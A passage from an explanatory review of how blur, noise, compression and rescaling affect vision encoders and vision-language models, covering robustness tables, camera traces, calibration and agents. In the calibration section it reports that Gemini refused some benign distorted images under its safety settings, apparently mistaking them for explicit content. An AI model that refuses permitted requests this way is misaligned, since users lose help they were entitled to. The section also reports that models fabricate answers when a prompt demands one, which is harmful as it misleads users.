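| The same with Mint | 33.0% | 39.6% | 58.2% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 35.5% | 70.0% | 48.2% | 59.0% |
| The same with Mint | 59.0% | 75.8% | 66.6% | 71.0% |

Mint used the same corrupted images and no correct labels, so some of the information that CLIP failed to use must have survived the corruption. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the encoder, because the text vectors changed too. Every image in a test run also had the same kind of corruption, which makes a shared shift easier to correct than in a mixed stream of photographs. *Uniformity First* (2025) likewise found that CLIP's vectors bunch together under corruption.

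### Traces of the camera and the software

Even processing too slight for people to notice can be detected in the vectors that encoders produce. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders by training a linear classifier to predict how software had processed an image from the image's vector. With CLIP-type encoders, the classifier could exceed 80% accuracy for the amount of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing on ImageNet. Guessing would score 17% for compression, which had six levels, and 33% for the other two. The interpolation method was harder to identify, but accuracy with the best encoders was still well above the 25% expected by chance.

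The vectors also contained traces of the camera. Ramos and colleagues covered 95% of each image so that the classifier couldn't use the picture's content, since people might, for instance, mostly photograph birds with certain lenses. The classifier still identified which of nine companies made the camera with more than 20% accuracy for every CLIP-type encoder and more than 30% for some, compared with 11% by chance.

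These traces can override content, but only under certain conditions. Ramos and colleagues classified each test image by the labels of its nearest neighbours among the training images, and varied the processing:

- When all the training images had the same processing and the test image had different processing, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal.
- When training images of the wrong classes shared the test image's processing and those of the right class didn't, accuracy fell sharply for some encoders.

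A mismatch in image quality mostly cancels out when it affects right and wrong neighbours alike. But if some images are more compressed than others, a heavily compressed picture of a dog can end up closer to a heavily compressed cat than to a cleanly saved dog. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. The interpolation method mostly had an insignificant effect.

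Ramos and colleagues also photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera. An encoder had to match each photograph to its counterpart from the other kind of camera. One encoder was almost always right, but its accuracy fell below 85% when the wrong candidates came from the same kind of camera as the query. An ordinary corruption test, which alters every test image in the same way, would miss this problem.

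CLIP-type encoders retained the most traces of image processing, and encoders trained without labels generally retained the least. Training without labels uses heavily altered pictures, which probably makes the encoders less sensitive to such differences. Ramos and colleagues tested this by training a CLIP-type model with and without alterations, and the alterations reduced the traces.

### Convolutions, patches and local geometry

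It is less clear whether the encoder's architecture matters. *Edge Reliability Gap* cites Tu and colleagues as showing that it strongly affects sensitivity to blur. Their study covers 84 CLIP models, but the relevant part uses only those trained on LAION, a collection of web images with captions. That part applies six of Kar and colleagues' depth-aware corruptions, including near focus, far focus and two kinds of motion blur, but doesn't use Gaussian blur.

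Tu and colleagues plotted accuracy on corrupted images against accuracy on clean ones. The line was steeper for convolutional encoders than for vision transformers, and the difference grew with severity, so they concluded that convolutional encoders are more robust. A steeper line means that each extra point of clean accuracy goes with a larger gain on corrupted images, but it doesn't show how far apart two particular models are. The convolutional ConvNeXt-Base and the transformer ViT-B/16, trained on the same two billion LAION images, both averaged 64% on seven ordinary and shifted test sets. At the highest severity of the depth-aware corruptions, they scored 35% and 34%. Training ViT-B/16 on a better-filtered collection of the same size raised its score from 34% to 40%, so in this comparison the choice of training data mattered more than the architecture.

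Saxena and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for the failures in VLM-RobustBench. They suggest that a transformer encoder learns what image patches usually look like, and that glass blur, bending and interpolation rearrange the contents of patches so that the patches no longer match what it has learned. Noise, compression and brightness changes leave those contents where they are, so they should do less harm.

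Saxena and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and their evidence is the ranking of the corruptions. Mild glass blur lowered the nine models' MMBench scores by 8.1 points on average, while the strongest brightness change lowered them by 1.6. Bending the picture, which displaces its contents without removing much detail, was also among the most harmful changes. However, inverting the colours leaves every edge in place, and it lowered scores by 10.1 points. Inversion makes some colour questions unfair, but removing colour altogether lowered scores by only 3.2 points. Strong shot noise also reduced Gemma's score more than mild glass blur did. The large losses from upsampling are weak support for the hypothesis, since a crop may have caused them.

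In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) shifted images sideways or up and down, wrapping the part pushed off one edge round to the opposite edge. Unless the shift matches the patch grid, it changes the contents of nearly every patch. Yet Qwen3-VL-2B changed its answer in only 6.2% of trials, compared with 7.9% after rescaling and 12.2% after rotation. The shifts turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, so accuracy barely changed. The test is indirect, but misalignment with the grid alone seems to do little harm.

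That leaves disorder within a patch as a possible cause. A direct test would shuffle pixels over the same distance within patches and across their borders, then compare the encoder's vectors. If patches are the cause, the result should depend on where the borders lie.

### Between the encoder and the answer

Testing the encoder alone can be a misleading guide to what the language model can do with the encoder's vectors. Tu and colleagues showed this by combining two encoders with three language models in LLaVA. The combined models had to name the object in computer-generated pictures with unusual backgrounds, choosing from four options. The three wrong options were the ones that the CLIP encoder scored as most plausible.

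| | CLIP encoder | SigLIP encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone, matching pictures to captions | 14% | 69% |
| With Mistral | 37% | 46% |
| With Llama 2 | 49% | 62% |
| With Vicuna | 57% | 59% |

The encoders were 55 points apart on their own, but only 2 points apart when joined to Vicuna. CLIP's vectors evidently contained information about the object that its caption matching didn't use. The wrong options were chosen to confuse CLIP, which exaggerates the difference between the encoders. The pictures weren't blurred or noisy, but low accuracy on degraded pictures wouldn't prove that CLIP's vectors are useless to a language model either.

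The connector may also affect robustness. *Response Wide Shut?* found that vision-language models were fairly robust to common noise and blur, and that the connector's output was more stable in the BLIP family than in LLaVA, which uses a simpler connector. But these models differ in other parts too, and a connector that passes on less detail would also look more stable.

Some models replace the encoder's vectors with codes from a fixed list, much as text becomes words from a vocabulary. In these models, blur can affect the language-model layers only if it changes at least one code. *Where Hallucinations Live* (2026) found that blur disturbed the early language-model layers of one such model, Chameleon, but not those of another, VILA-U. Its explanation is that Chameleon's image codes are sensitive to blur and VILA-U's are not.

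Researchers can trace where visual information goes inside the language model by copying its internal signals from one run into another. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-VL-4B received a picture of pure random noise, while the signals at the text positions came from a run with the real picture. The model then correctly answered 95% of questions about relations and 82% of recognition questions. With a black picture instead of noise, the recognition figure was 92%, so noise may interfere with recognition as well as remove information. The same technique could locate the damage from blur. If signals from a sharp picture restore the right answer when copied in after the encoder but not before it, the damage occurs in the encoder.

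*Corrupted but Correct* (2026) attributes the final outcome to the language model. It tracked how highly the model ranked the correct word at each stage. The visual vectors entering the language model had changed by about the same amount whether or not the model went on to fail. The difference between failures and successes appeared around layers 15 to 18 of 28. However, the study concerns adversarial changes, which are designed to mislead a model. Strong blur, by contrast, can remove the information needed to answer before the language model receives anything.

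Changing an image can affect a model internally without changing its answer. Wani and colleagues measured the similarity of Qwen3-VL-2B's final internal vectors before and after an image change, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Similarity was about 0.99 for small shifts and crops but 0.87 when misleading text was added to the picture, and many answers stayed the same even with the added text. On questions about whether an object is present, altered images made models answer more cautiously, which reduced false claims that an object was there. In a test where "no" is usually correct, this caution could look like better vision.

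### Whether a model recognises that a picture is too poor to read

A model could avoid many mistakes by saying that it can't read the picture. Ramos and colleagues' linear classifiers suggest that an encoder's vectors often contain signs of poor image quality, but the language model still has to use them. Borszukovszki and colleagues tested this in 2025 by asking GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus to state their confidence with each answer. They used 36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 counting tasks, and degraded the images with Gaussian noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression at five severities.

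They grouped the answers by stated confidence and computed the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\big|,$$

where group $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $n$ answers. On the easy questions, accuracy fell slightly as the images got worse, but confidence stayed fairly stable. The gap grew noticeably only with Gaussian noise. On the hard questions, it grew with all three corruptions. In one example, Claude placed a bridge in Kyoto at Lake Como in Italy when the photograph was badly blurred, with a stated confidence of at least 60%.

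The models sometimes declined to answer questions about badly degraded images. Borszukovszki and colleagues left these refusals out of the scores, which can make a model look better calibrated without any change in its confidence. Suppose a model gives 24 right and 12 wrong answers, all with 90% confidence. Its accuracy is 67%, 23 points below its confidence. If it declines six of the questions it would have got wrong, its accuracy on the rest is 80% and the gap is 10 points. On the easy questions, GPT-4V refused defocused images far more often than the other two models, and it was also the best calibrated on them. Gemini also refused eight images under its safety settings, probably because it mistook the distortion for explicit content.

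These three models are now old. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* found that newer and larger models handled anomalous and ambiguous images better than earlier ones, but still tended to follow instructions so strictly that they made things up. A model may therefore give an answer when the prompt demands one, even if the image can't support it.

Confidence calculated from a model's word probabilities isn't always a better guide. In *Edge Reliability Gap*, the compressed Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 99.9% confidence on 2,000 questions about undamaged photographs but got only 55.6% right. Every answer was in the highest confidence group, so a user could hardly have used the model's confidence to spot wrong answers. SmolVLM2 was less accurate but better calibrated on these questions, with a calibration error of 0.23 compared with Qwen's 0.44.

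### Robots and computer-use agents

When a system acts on images, a failed task is even harder to trace to the vision encoder, because planning and control can also go wrong. Saxena and colleagues expect robots built on vision-language models to inherit the models' visual weaknesses, but they tested only the models. In *RoboStressBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues also test the vision-language model, using scenes like those a robot encounters. They argue that clean images and isolated alterations cover too few of the visual difficulties in physical scenes. Testing the model separately keeps motor errors out of the score, but it doesn't show how often a visual mistake would make the robot fail.

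For computer-use agents, which operate software by looking at screenshots, rescaling is the most relevant of the three operations, because a screenshot has no lens blur or sensor noise. If the software halves a screenshot's width, strokes that repeat every 3 pixels are lost, and a 5-pixel error in locating a button becomes a 10-pixel error on the real screen. To check whether a failure was visual, a tester could rerun the task and give the agent the screen's text and button positions separately. If the agent then succeeds, it probably misread the screenshot the first time.
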